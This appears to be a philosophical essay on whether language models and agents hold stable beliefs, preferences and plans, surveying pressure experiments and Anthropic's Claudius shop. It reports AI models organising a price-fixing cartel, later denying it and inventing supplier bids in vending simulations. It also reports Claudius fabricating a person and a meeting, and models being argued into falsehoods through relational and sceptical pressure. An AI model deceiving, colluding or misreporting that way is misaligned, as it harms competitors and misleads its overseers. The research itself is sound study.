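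The robots do not contradict the theorem. They had a few built-in goals and mostly reacted to what was in front of them, so they resemble the short-sighted agents that the theorem does not cover. Chess shows a limit of Brooks's slogan. A player can see where the pieces are by looking at the board, but she cannot see what would happen if she moved her knight. She could find out by moving it, but the rules do not let her take the move back. An agent that has to choose between futures it cannot try out needs something to represent them.

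It is less clear that Brooks's robots were agents than that they were competent. Their designers had worked out in advance which responses would be useful, and on Butlin's view a robot programmed to move efficiently through a maze is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that the robots did nothing to keep themselves in existence. The best argument for their agency is that dogs and toddlers also do a great deal by responding to what is in front of them, and we still count a toddler as acting when she hasn't stopped to plan.

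## Whether chatbots keep their beliefs and preferences under pressure

A toddler who reaches for a biscuit without stopping to plan usually still wants it however her father says no. It is harder to judge whether chatbots have stable beliefs and preferences, because their answers can change when a user rewords a question or insists.

Such changes matter because a belief or desire can explain someone's actions only if it lasts throughout them. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket on Monday, packs on Thursday and goes to the station on Friday. Her wish to visit her sister explains all three actions, and it also suggests that she will catch the next train if she misses the first. If she had this wish when asked about "seeing family" but not when asked about "travelling north", it would explain little. Each action would need its own explanation, which would have to include the words she had last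 heard.

### Two meanings of commitment

Philosophers use "commitment" in two ways. In the functional sense, a commitment is a lasting state that guides what a system infers and does. In the normative sense, a speaker takes on a commitment by making a claim and is then answerable for that claim.

Robert Brandom, who holds the second kind of view, compares conversation to a game in which players keep score of what each is committed to. Someone who says a cake contains almonds is also committed to the claim that it contains nuts. If the others challenge her, she must give a reason for her claim or withdraw it. John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith require more than skill at this game. Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn", and Smith argues that real judgement requires holding oneself accountable to the world, so that being right matters to the judge.

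A commitment can be a lasting state that guides behaviour or a responsibility to answer for what one says, and a system can have either without the other. A dog waiting by the cupboard has the first kind, but nobody expects it to give reasons. A press officer has to answer for statements she may not believe. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, passengers will hold the airline to the promise rather than the chatbot, even if the chatbot repeats it consistently.

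The criterion of stable representational commitment uses "commitment" in the functional sense. Requiring answerability would exclude dogs, so it is a better condition for making assertions, or for being a responsible agent, than for being an agent. Answerability is also hard to test by experiment, whereas one can at least observe whether a state lasts and what it does. The simplest functional accounts are based only on answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked directly. But a belief that showed up only in answers to direct questions would explain very little of what an agent does.

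### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's internal states instead. They point out that the usual ways of finding out what people really believe don't work on language models. For example, offering a model a bet won't show how confident it is, because it can't collect the winnings. They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

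The first is accuracy. The state should usually be right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success. But accuracy alone is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, like those that read the Othello board, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did well, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

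Coherence requires the model to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equivalent. Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model's confidence in the two possibilities should add up to 100%. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

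Uniformity means that a model represents truth in the same way whatever the subject, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Some weak evidence against it comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that a model seemed to separate true from false differently for positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. Uniformity seems the least important condition for agency, since a system could keep track of the truth in several ways and act on all of them.

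The remaining condition, use, requires the state to influence what the model does. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers alter the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it represents that claim as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was probably guiding its advice.

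Stability over time is not on the list. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss it separately and leave the question open, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality places any demands on how beliefs at different times fit together. On the standard Bayesian view it does. If someone learns E and nothing else, her new confidence in a hypothesis H should be

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

which is the confidence she previously had in H on the supposition that E was true. If she learns nothing, her confidence should stay where it was. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but are reluctant to require it across training, when the model's parameters are changing. Their caution makes sense for a theory of what a model believes at a given moment. A theory of agency has more reason to require stability, because even making a cup of tea takes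 several minutes.

### Whether a model can be at fault for contradicting itself

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because these standards apply to her and she fails to meet them. If they don't apply to a language model, just as they don't apply to a toaster, then its contradictions are not failures of any kind.

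Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on its training. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. When developers first train a model to predict text, they adjust its internal states only to improve its predictions. A false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it improved the predictions, so even an accurate world model is not yet a set of beliefs. The training text is also full of contradictions, so there is no reason to expect a model of it to be consistent. But developers then train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true. A contradiction is then a fault, because two contradictory states can't both be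 true.

This argument depends heavily on what the raters reward. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they take to be true. A more serious problem is that raters also like agreement, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe this stage of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false claim may therefore be giving up accuracy for agreement, when its training selected for both. The argument also seems to threaten human beliefs, because natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction. Human beliefs track the truth because doing so was often useful, and a model that predicts text may track it for the same reason.

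Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim. One asks it whether the claim is true and adds up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of agreeing, *a*, and to all the ways of disagreeing, *d*. The strength of the belief is

a / (a + d)

If a model assigns a 72% probability to agreeing, 8% to disagreeing and 20% to replies that avoid the question, the strength of its belief is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. A stronger belief should be harder to give up, but this number comes from one question in one context. If it changes with the context, without new evidence, the model did not have a stable belief of strength 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues add that the measure would not work for a model that lies.

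### Persuading a chatbot that the Earth is flat

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, a preprint, tried to argue 16 language models out of claims that hardly anyone doubts. Eight of the models were available in October 2025 and eight were successors available in February 2026. The false claims were that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Every conversation began with the model rejecting the claim. The researchers then used four kinds of challenge:

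- epistemic challenges, which argued that the model knows nothing and only repeats patterns from its training data
- relational challenges, which asked it to trust the user as a friend or partner
- concession exploitation, which used its earlier admissions against it
- meta-argumentative challenges, which criticised how it was arguing, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then finding a graceful way out

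None of the challenges offered evidence about the claim itself. The model failed if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty. The researchers ran each combination of model and claim five times, each time in a new conversation.

Every model failed under some form of pressure. The October models usually gave in after three to eight turns, and relational pressure alone was enough for all eight. A DeepSeek model agreed to stop hiding behind its training data and declared that the Earth is flat. After a similar appeal to trust, GPT-4o said that ships on a flat Earth recede without dipping below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp.

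Several of the February models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted this kind of appeal. They pointed out inconsistencies in the user's requests and sometimes let the conversation fail rather than give in. The researchers then argued that a system that learned everything from data can only check the data using what it learned, and so has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. When that failed, they criticised the model's style of arguing, and the remaining models gave way.

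This is fairly good evidence that no tested model held these claims immovably, but it gives little indication of how often they gave way. Sokol and colleagues count a model as failing if it gave way in any of its five runs, so one that held out in four is scored the same as one that gave way in all five. They also don't distinguish endorsing a false claim from suspending judgement, although declaring that 2 + 2 = 5 is much worse than declining to say. The paper describes the conversations in one place as ending when the model failed and in another as always continuing for 20 turns. An abstract of an earlier version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The later text more reasonably claims only that the models didn't protect these five claims under every challenge.

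A sceptical argument also differs somewhat from mere pressure. A philosophy student who can't refute Descartes might say she doesn't know whether she has hands, but still act as if she does when she picks up her pen. A better test of a chatbot would be to see what it does after conceding that the Earth is flat. If someone asks for the quickest flight from Chile to Australia and it plans a route that makes sense only on a globe, its old belief is still guiding it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a test of this kind, asking a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes its earlier claim or is merely stating it. GPT-4o's description of the ships and the lamp fits the flat-Earth claim, but doesn't show that the model believed it, since a novelist could write the same description without believing the Earth is flat.

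### Drift without an opponent

A model's answers can also shift when nobody is arguing with it. In *From Drift to Coherence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one long list. The models could see their earlier answers, but these contained no new information about the world. Before each answer, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to every option.

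If θₙ stands for these probabilities after n answers, they should satisfy

E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

for any number k of further answers. The probabilities may move up or down with the particular answers the model happens to give, but on average they should stay where they are. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Suppose a man thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and already knows that in an hour he will think it is 50%, though he expects to learn nothing in the meantime. There is something wrong with his present opinion or with the one he expects to have.

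The models violated this condition at first. Averaged over many lists, the probabilities drifted noticeably during about the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift was much smaller if the list began with five answers the model had given when asked the question separately. Training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones also reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a true belief all along but can't express it immediately. Their own results make this hard to accept. Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% of questions correctly on a test of common sense when asked directly. When the researchers instead took its answers from a long list without the five starting answers, it got 50%, and on two other tests its score fell by 15 and 18 percentage points. The state it settled into was more stable but less accurate. It may have settled only because a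 list of answers strongly cues it to continue in the same way. If it was just copying its earlier answers, its stability is not much evidence of belief. Kim and colleagues say that the mechanism isn't fully clear.

A model that makes a mistake halfway through a problem will often contradict itself, so inconsistency is easily confused with a lack of skill. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this confusion by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They examined whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the conversation grew longer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on computer code and mathematics improved consistency, but models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues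 conclude that keeping a belief and avoiding obvious contradictions are not necessarily linked.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model plays a guessing game in which it sees a set of numbers, is supposed to choose one silently, and answers questions about it. A checker then looks for contradictions in the answers. As the title indicates, the models' internal beliefs were not very stable. But even if a model never contradicted itself, that would not prove it had chosen a number, because it could make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. One test would be to stop the game, copy the conversation several times, and ask the model for its number in each copy. If it gave different numbers that all fitted the answers so far, it would have been consistent without having committed to one.

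### Preferences that depend on the question

An agent's goals also have to last, and researchers have tested models' goals mainly by asking them what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes by replying "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the options in the opposite order and combined the results.

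They then tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome x an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average utilities are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices it has not yet seen, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

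Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive, and their answers were more consistent when the researchers varied how they presented a comparison. Their preferences also rarely formed cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of their values are disturbing, such as when models valued themselves above people.

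Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, varying only the order of the options (from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse) and whether the model replied with a number or the full text of the option. These changes significantly affected every model's answers. The effect was often larger than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also reported that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not hold up when a model could say it was indifferent.

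Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the options, so the method records it as indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove the bias from the estimate, but the bias can still affect the model's real decisions, where the options appear in only one order. Forcing a choice has a similar effect. Someone who barely cares which of two parrots she gets might still choose the green one slightly more often, and enough comparisons would turn many such leanings into a tidy ranking that is real but explains little of what she does.

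Averaging can't account for all of the results, because larger models also became more consistent across different presentations of the same choice. The two studies are compatible if models have some real leanings that affect their answers less than the format does. Both studies rely largely on what models say they prefer, though Khan and colleagues also had models choose between job applicants' cover letters, which is a little closer to acting on a preference. For judging agency, whether a model does anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest matters more than how it ranks 500 of them.

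### A tentative case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that there is good evidence for one half of what belief and desire require. The first half is having internal representations of the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet each of them:

- Their internal states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
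- Those states affect what the model produces.
- The model can reason with them in familiar ways.
- Their structure mirrors what they represent, as when a model's states for colours stand in relations like those between the colours themselves.
- They result from a process of selection, namely training.

The Othello network is one of their main examples. They also reply to sceptics, including those who think a system trained only on text can't represent anything outside text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, because training selects states that help the model predict well, whether or not they are true.

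The other half is having stable dispositions to act. For Goldstein and Levinstein, this depends on whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They consider its behaviour in games some evidence that they are, because playing well seems to require the kind of planning that beliefs and desires make possible, but they don't consider it decisive.

This division seems right. Interpretability research has made much more progress on what models represent than on what they want, and the experiments on stability mostly bear on what they want. But games are a favourable setting, because the rules supply the goal and every move is a reminder of it. Playing to win for an hour shows that a chatbot can pursue a goal someone has just given it, but may not show that it has any goals that would persist when the subject changes.

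Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish the language model from the chatbot that developers build on it. They think questions about representation mainly concern the model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot. If so, stable representations in the model don't guarantee that the chatbot has stable beliefs.

### Wavering people and changing personas

People's preferences can be unstable too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one response was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the description said that 400 would die. Few would conclude from this that the participants were not agents. Sokol and colleagues ran no tests on people, so they can't say how many undergraduates would keep maintaining that the Earth is round after 20 rounds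 of sceptical argument, and some would probably give in just to end the conversation.

This is a good reason not to demand perfect stability, but it doesn't show that people and chatbots are equally unstable. People change their answers mostly on difficult or unfamiliar questions, and even those who answered inconsistently about the disease had thousands of everyday beliefs that rewording a question would not change. Sokol and colleagues cite work by Jared Moore and others that found a similar pattern in language models, which were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. The difference between people and models may therefore be one of degree, and nobody has measured it properly for extreme conversations.

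An agent should change its beliefs when it gets new evidence, for example that a bridge it thought was sound has broken. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes information that should revise a model's beliefs from information that should not. But open-mindedness is a poor defence of a model that accepts a flat Earth for the sake of friendship, because friendship is not evidence about the Earth. Models that give in easily are not necessarily good at learning, either. In another study that Sokol and colleagues describe, from 2024, Bryan Wilie and others found that even large models did little better than chance at revising their beliefs in reasoning tasks. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

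The suggestion that the instability belongs to the persona and not to the model is harder to answer. An actor who plays a flat-Earther and then an astronomer has not changed his mind about the Earth's shape. Perhaps the DeepSeek model still represented the Earth as round and was only playing a loyal friend. Sokol and colleagues told the models to adopt the claim and not merely entertain it, and they excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but they admit that they can't rule out unannounced pretence. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a failure in performance does not always reveal a lack of competence, because something unrelated may have interfered. Researchers could use probes to test whether the model's internal representation of the Earth's shape changes when its answer does.

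Even if the representation stayed the same while a chatbot played a role, that would only partly support the case for agency. The actor's real beliefs explain what he does in the theatre, such as stopping at the edge of the stage. If a chatbot's knowledge that the Earth is round had no effect on what it did while playing a flat-Earther, that knowledge would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. If the knowledge still affected its advice about flights, the case for agency would be much stronger. That result would also raise the question of whether the agent is the model, the persona or a larger system that includes both, which matters more when a system keeps plans for weeks.

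### How much stability to require

A reasonable criterion would require a belief or goal to last about as long as the actions it explains. A goal that lasts for one conversation can explain what a chatbot does in that conversation, even if the next one starts afresh. It can explain a project that continues the following month only if something, perhaps a file of notes, carries the goal over. Forgetting between conversations therefore counts only against agency over longer periods.

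A belief or preference should also survive changes irrelevant to its content, such as reordered options or an equivalent wording. Occasional failures shouldn't matter, since people have them too, but an answer that depends more on the format than on the question is not evidence of a preference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to truthfulness in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They say a model's beliefs must be correct and must also survive changes of context.

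How firmly a system should resist pressure depends on how confident it is. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model should not, on average, defer to users more often when it is more confident than when it is less confident. Under this standard, systems can differ in how stubborn they are, as people do. A chatbot could give way easily on the best route to the station and still count as having beliefs, provided it gave way less easily on 2 + 2 = 4. A model that always deferred would also meet the standard, so the standard needs to be combined with some minimum level of resistance.

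By these standards, there is a fair case that chatbots hold stable beliefs about simple facts in ordinary conversation. The case is weaker under sustained attack, though it seems to be improving. Sokol and colleagues note that Anthropic has since trained Claude Opus 4.7, which they did not test, on artificial examples of users pushing back. This training might produce a firmer belief or just a habit of refusing certain appeals, and telling which would require challenges that the training did not include. Such methods may also have limits, which Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found to depend heavily on the model in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*.

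The evidence for stable preferences is weaker, because much of it comes from survey answers. A better experiment would test whether a model still acts on a stated preference when doing so takes more work. For example, if a model's answers favor protecting a user's files over finishing quickly, researchers could give it a dozen differently worded tasks in which protecting the files takes twenty extra steps, and count how often it completes those steps.

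## Claude as a shopkeeper

A shopkeeper who claims to care about profit has to act on that claim every day, often while customers are asking for something else. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, which later built Butter-Bench, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

### A month in charge of a fridge

Anthropic's report on this first phase, *Project Vend*, describes a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The shopkeeper, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, was a language agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to its prompt, it owned a vending machine, its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also described it as "a digital agent" that could pay people at Andon Labs by the hour to do physical work.

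Claudius could search the web, change prices, and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic's staff. It could also email what appeared to be wholesalers, but Andon Labs was playing their part. Claudius could keep notes, which it needed because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once.

Claudius found suppliers quickly, reordered products when they ran low and refused requests for harmful goods, but the shop lost money. Six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cost $15 online, but when a customer offered $100 for them, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Someone jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices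 without checking its costs. Buying a large number of metal cubes to sell at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Staff also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

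On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah from Andon Labs", a person who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting at which security said that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but after passing on this explanation Claudius went back to running the shop as before. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or how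 it ended.

### Plans that settle the matter

People also announce plans and drop them, so it is not obvious how much the return of the discount codes counts against Claudius. Bratman's theory of intention, from his 1987 book, helps to answer this. He argued that an intention is a commitment that settles what to do and shapes later thinking, whereas a desire, however strong, is only one consideration among others.

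Suppose a man has friends coming on Saturday and would happily cook either fish or lamb. Once he decides on fish, he has to work out where to buy it. He turns down an invitation to the cinema that evening and stops comparing fish with lamb. He should think again if the fishmonger closes, but not merely because he sees good lamb in a butcher's window. Bratman thought that people need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. He also held that plans should fit the planner's beliefs, so the man cannot coherently intend to cook on Saturday if he believes he will be abroad.

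Computer scientists built this idea into software in the late 1980s, some of them in collaboration with Bratman. A program with a belief-desire-intention architecture keeps separate stores of beliefs, goals and adopted plans, and repeats a cycle like this one:

1. Update the beliefs using new information.
2. Find options that would serve the goals, and discard those that conflict with plans already adopted.
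3. Adopt one of the remaining options as a plan, if there is room for another.
4. Carry out the next step of a plan.
5. Drop any plan that has succeeded or that now looks impossible.

Programmers can also decide how often the program reconsiders its plans. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simulated world to compare "bold" programs, which rarely reconsidered, with "cautious" ones. The bold programs did better when the world changed slowly and the cautious ones when it changed fast, so more stable plans are not always better.

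An entry in a list may not count as an "intention", but it plays the role Bratman described, because the program checks it on every cycle. A language agent's plan, by contrast, is a sentence in a message or a note. It affects what the agent does only if the system retrieves it and the language model then writes something that fits it, and neither is guaranteed.

### Which of the shopkeeper's plans held?

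Claudius's plan to end discounts soon stopped guiding its prices. The plan should have ruled out offering new codes, and Claudius should have kept to it when customers' requests contained no new information. A collapse in sales would have been a good reason to reconsider, but Anthropic doesn't mention one, and it describes customers cajoling Claudius over Slack. Claudius might have forgotten the plan, or it might have given way with the plan still in its context window, which would be more like weakness of will in a person.

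The decision to sell metal cubes had more effect, since Claudius went on to order them and quote prices. Bratman expected intentions to lead to this kind of reasoning from ends to means, though Claudius neglected the further end of making money. Claudius also kept reordering products that ran low, which could reflect the kind of standing intention Bratman called a policy. A much simpler explanation would be that low stock triggered each order, much as a low temperature triggers a thermostat, without any intention lasting between orders.

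Claudius promised to deliver orders wearing a blazer, although its prompt described it as digital. It may have temporarily had a false belief about its body, but Anthropic reports no steps towards making a delivery, which suggests that the promise was closer to a line of dialogue than to a plan. The emails to security are better evidence that something in the episode was guiding Claudius's actions.

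In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* let Claudius run a similar shop in its newsroom. A journalist who stocked it describes what happened in a Hebrew article for Globes, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. Claudius followed its rules strictly until almost 70 of her colleagues joined the Slack channel. After one of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, it announced that it would give its goods away. It handed out nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing", and lost over $1,000. Here pressure changed what a system did with real money, while Sokol and colleagues had shown only that it changes what chatbots say.

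### What improved and why

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up, reports that Claudius had become much better at ordinary business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had opened branches in New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 had replaced the original model, but Claudius had also gained a database of customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Staff had also grown tired of haggling, so one cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

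Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. The new prompt told Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The rule did what an intention should do, because it excluded hasty quotes and called for a particular next step. The rule did not come from Claudius, but this is only a limited objection, since a nurse who follows the hospital's checklist is still acting. However, a nurse can usually also keep to a plan of her own, while Claudius's best-known attempt to commit itself to a plan had failed within days.

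Adding a manager was less successful. Anthropic made an agent called Seymour Cash chief executive, and Cash announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that margins must not fall below 50%. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up the revenue entirely. If Cash intended to stop the shop giving money away, that intention changed only how the shop did so. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

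Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he admits that his agents do worse in messier businesses. One of them, Luna, handles hiring, stock and prices at a shop in San Francisco, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders.

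Another agent, Vendo, took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists. Lichtenberg reports that it rejected a forged letter of authorisation, which the newsroom's Claudius might well have accepted. But it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Such an error is dangerous for any planner, because a planner stops working on tasks it has recorded as done. Vendo ended up ordering everything the night before the conference.

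Goals seem to last better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In a version with competitors, it organised a price-fixing cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers, and denied this several simulated months later. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in competition while inventing supplier bids. These models were committed to profit in the sense that it kept guiding what they did, but they were much less committed in the sense of being answerable for what they told others.

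METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their 50% time horizons. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The original Claudius could run for a month with a horizon of about an hour because most of a shopkeeper's jobs are short. A system's horizon is weak evidence of whether it will keep to last week's decision when a customer asks for an exception.

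### Do language agents have beliefs and desires?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a description of its character, a growing record of its experiences and a plan for the day, all in ordinary English. Software retrieves the relevant entries and passes them to a language model, which writes what the character does next. The researchers gave one inhabitant the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited others, some of whom came. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the stored sentences represent facts and goals and together produce suitable behaviour, which they argue is enough for belief and desire on leading theories of both.

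The shop shows that a system's written goals can be a poor guide to its desires. Claudius had written instructions to make profits, but in the first phase a desire to please customers would have predicted its behaviour better. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful caused many of these problems, and compares the models' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the strongest influence on Claudius came from the model's parameters and appeared nowhere in its instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that people also have conflicting desires and often don't act on the one they profess. But then finding out what the system wants requires studying its behaviour and training as well as its stored sentences.

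Butlin asks whether language agents are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. A man might similarly run a shop by phoning a novelist every morning, asking what the shopkeeper in her book does next, and doing it. The shop might thrive, but the novelist would be choosing what made a good story. To meet Butlin's general condition for agency, the choices would need to result from learning that was sensitive to the outcomes of actions.

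Modern language models have had some training of this kind. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that developers reward models for solving mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The models learn to abandon a failing approach and try another. Arbel and colleagues think this makes them inclined, as well as able, to pursue goals. But Anthropic did not train Claudius to run a shop, and mentions rewarding sound business decisions only as a possible improvement. A refund might therefore still reflect how helpful assistants talk more than anything the model had learned about the effects of refunds.

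Van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does must always depend on three factors, which its actions change in turn:

- its accessible history, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings
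- its external environment

They accept that designers or nature supply an agent's original goals, but an agent also develops new ones. For example, some octopuses learn that they catch more prey alongside certain fish, and might then start looking for those fish. Single-celled organisms, including bacteria, do not qualify because their reactions depend on their kind and not on what they have learned as individuals, although a bacterium counts as an agent on living-body theories.

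Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, since people prepared them for particular uses and prescribed what they should learn. They thought the inhabitants of Smallville met the conditions for agency, but only within the simulation. Coscientist, a system that uses a language model to design and run real chemistry experiments, seemed to them more like a tool. They suggested combining Smallville's design with Coscientist's.

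Claudius was quite close to such a combination. It had a record of its own past, a set of tools and real customers. It also took on new aims, such as launching a pre-order service called "Custom Concierge" after a customer's suggestion. Its weakness was in using its history, because it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not say how strongly the past must influence an agent. The original Claudius passes if any influence is enough, but it probably fails if experience must usually correct what the system does.

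### What was the agent?

"Claudius" could refer to several things, including the model's weights (its parameters). But the weights did not change while the shop was running, so they cannot have stored the plan to end discounts. Treating the weights as the agent would also mean, oddly, that a single agent turned down more than a hundred of its own requests in the second phase, when Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model.

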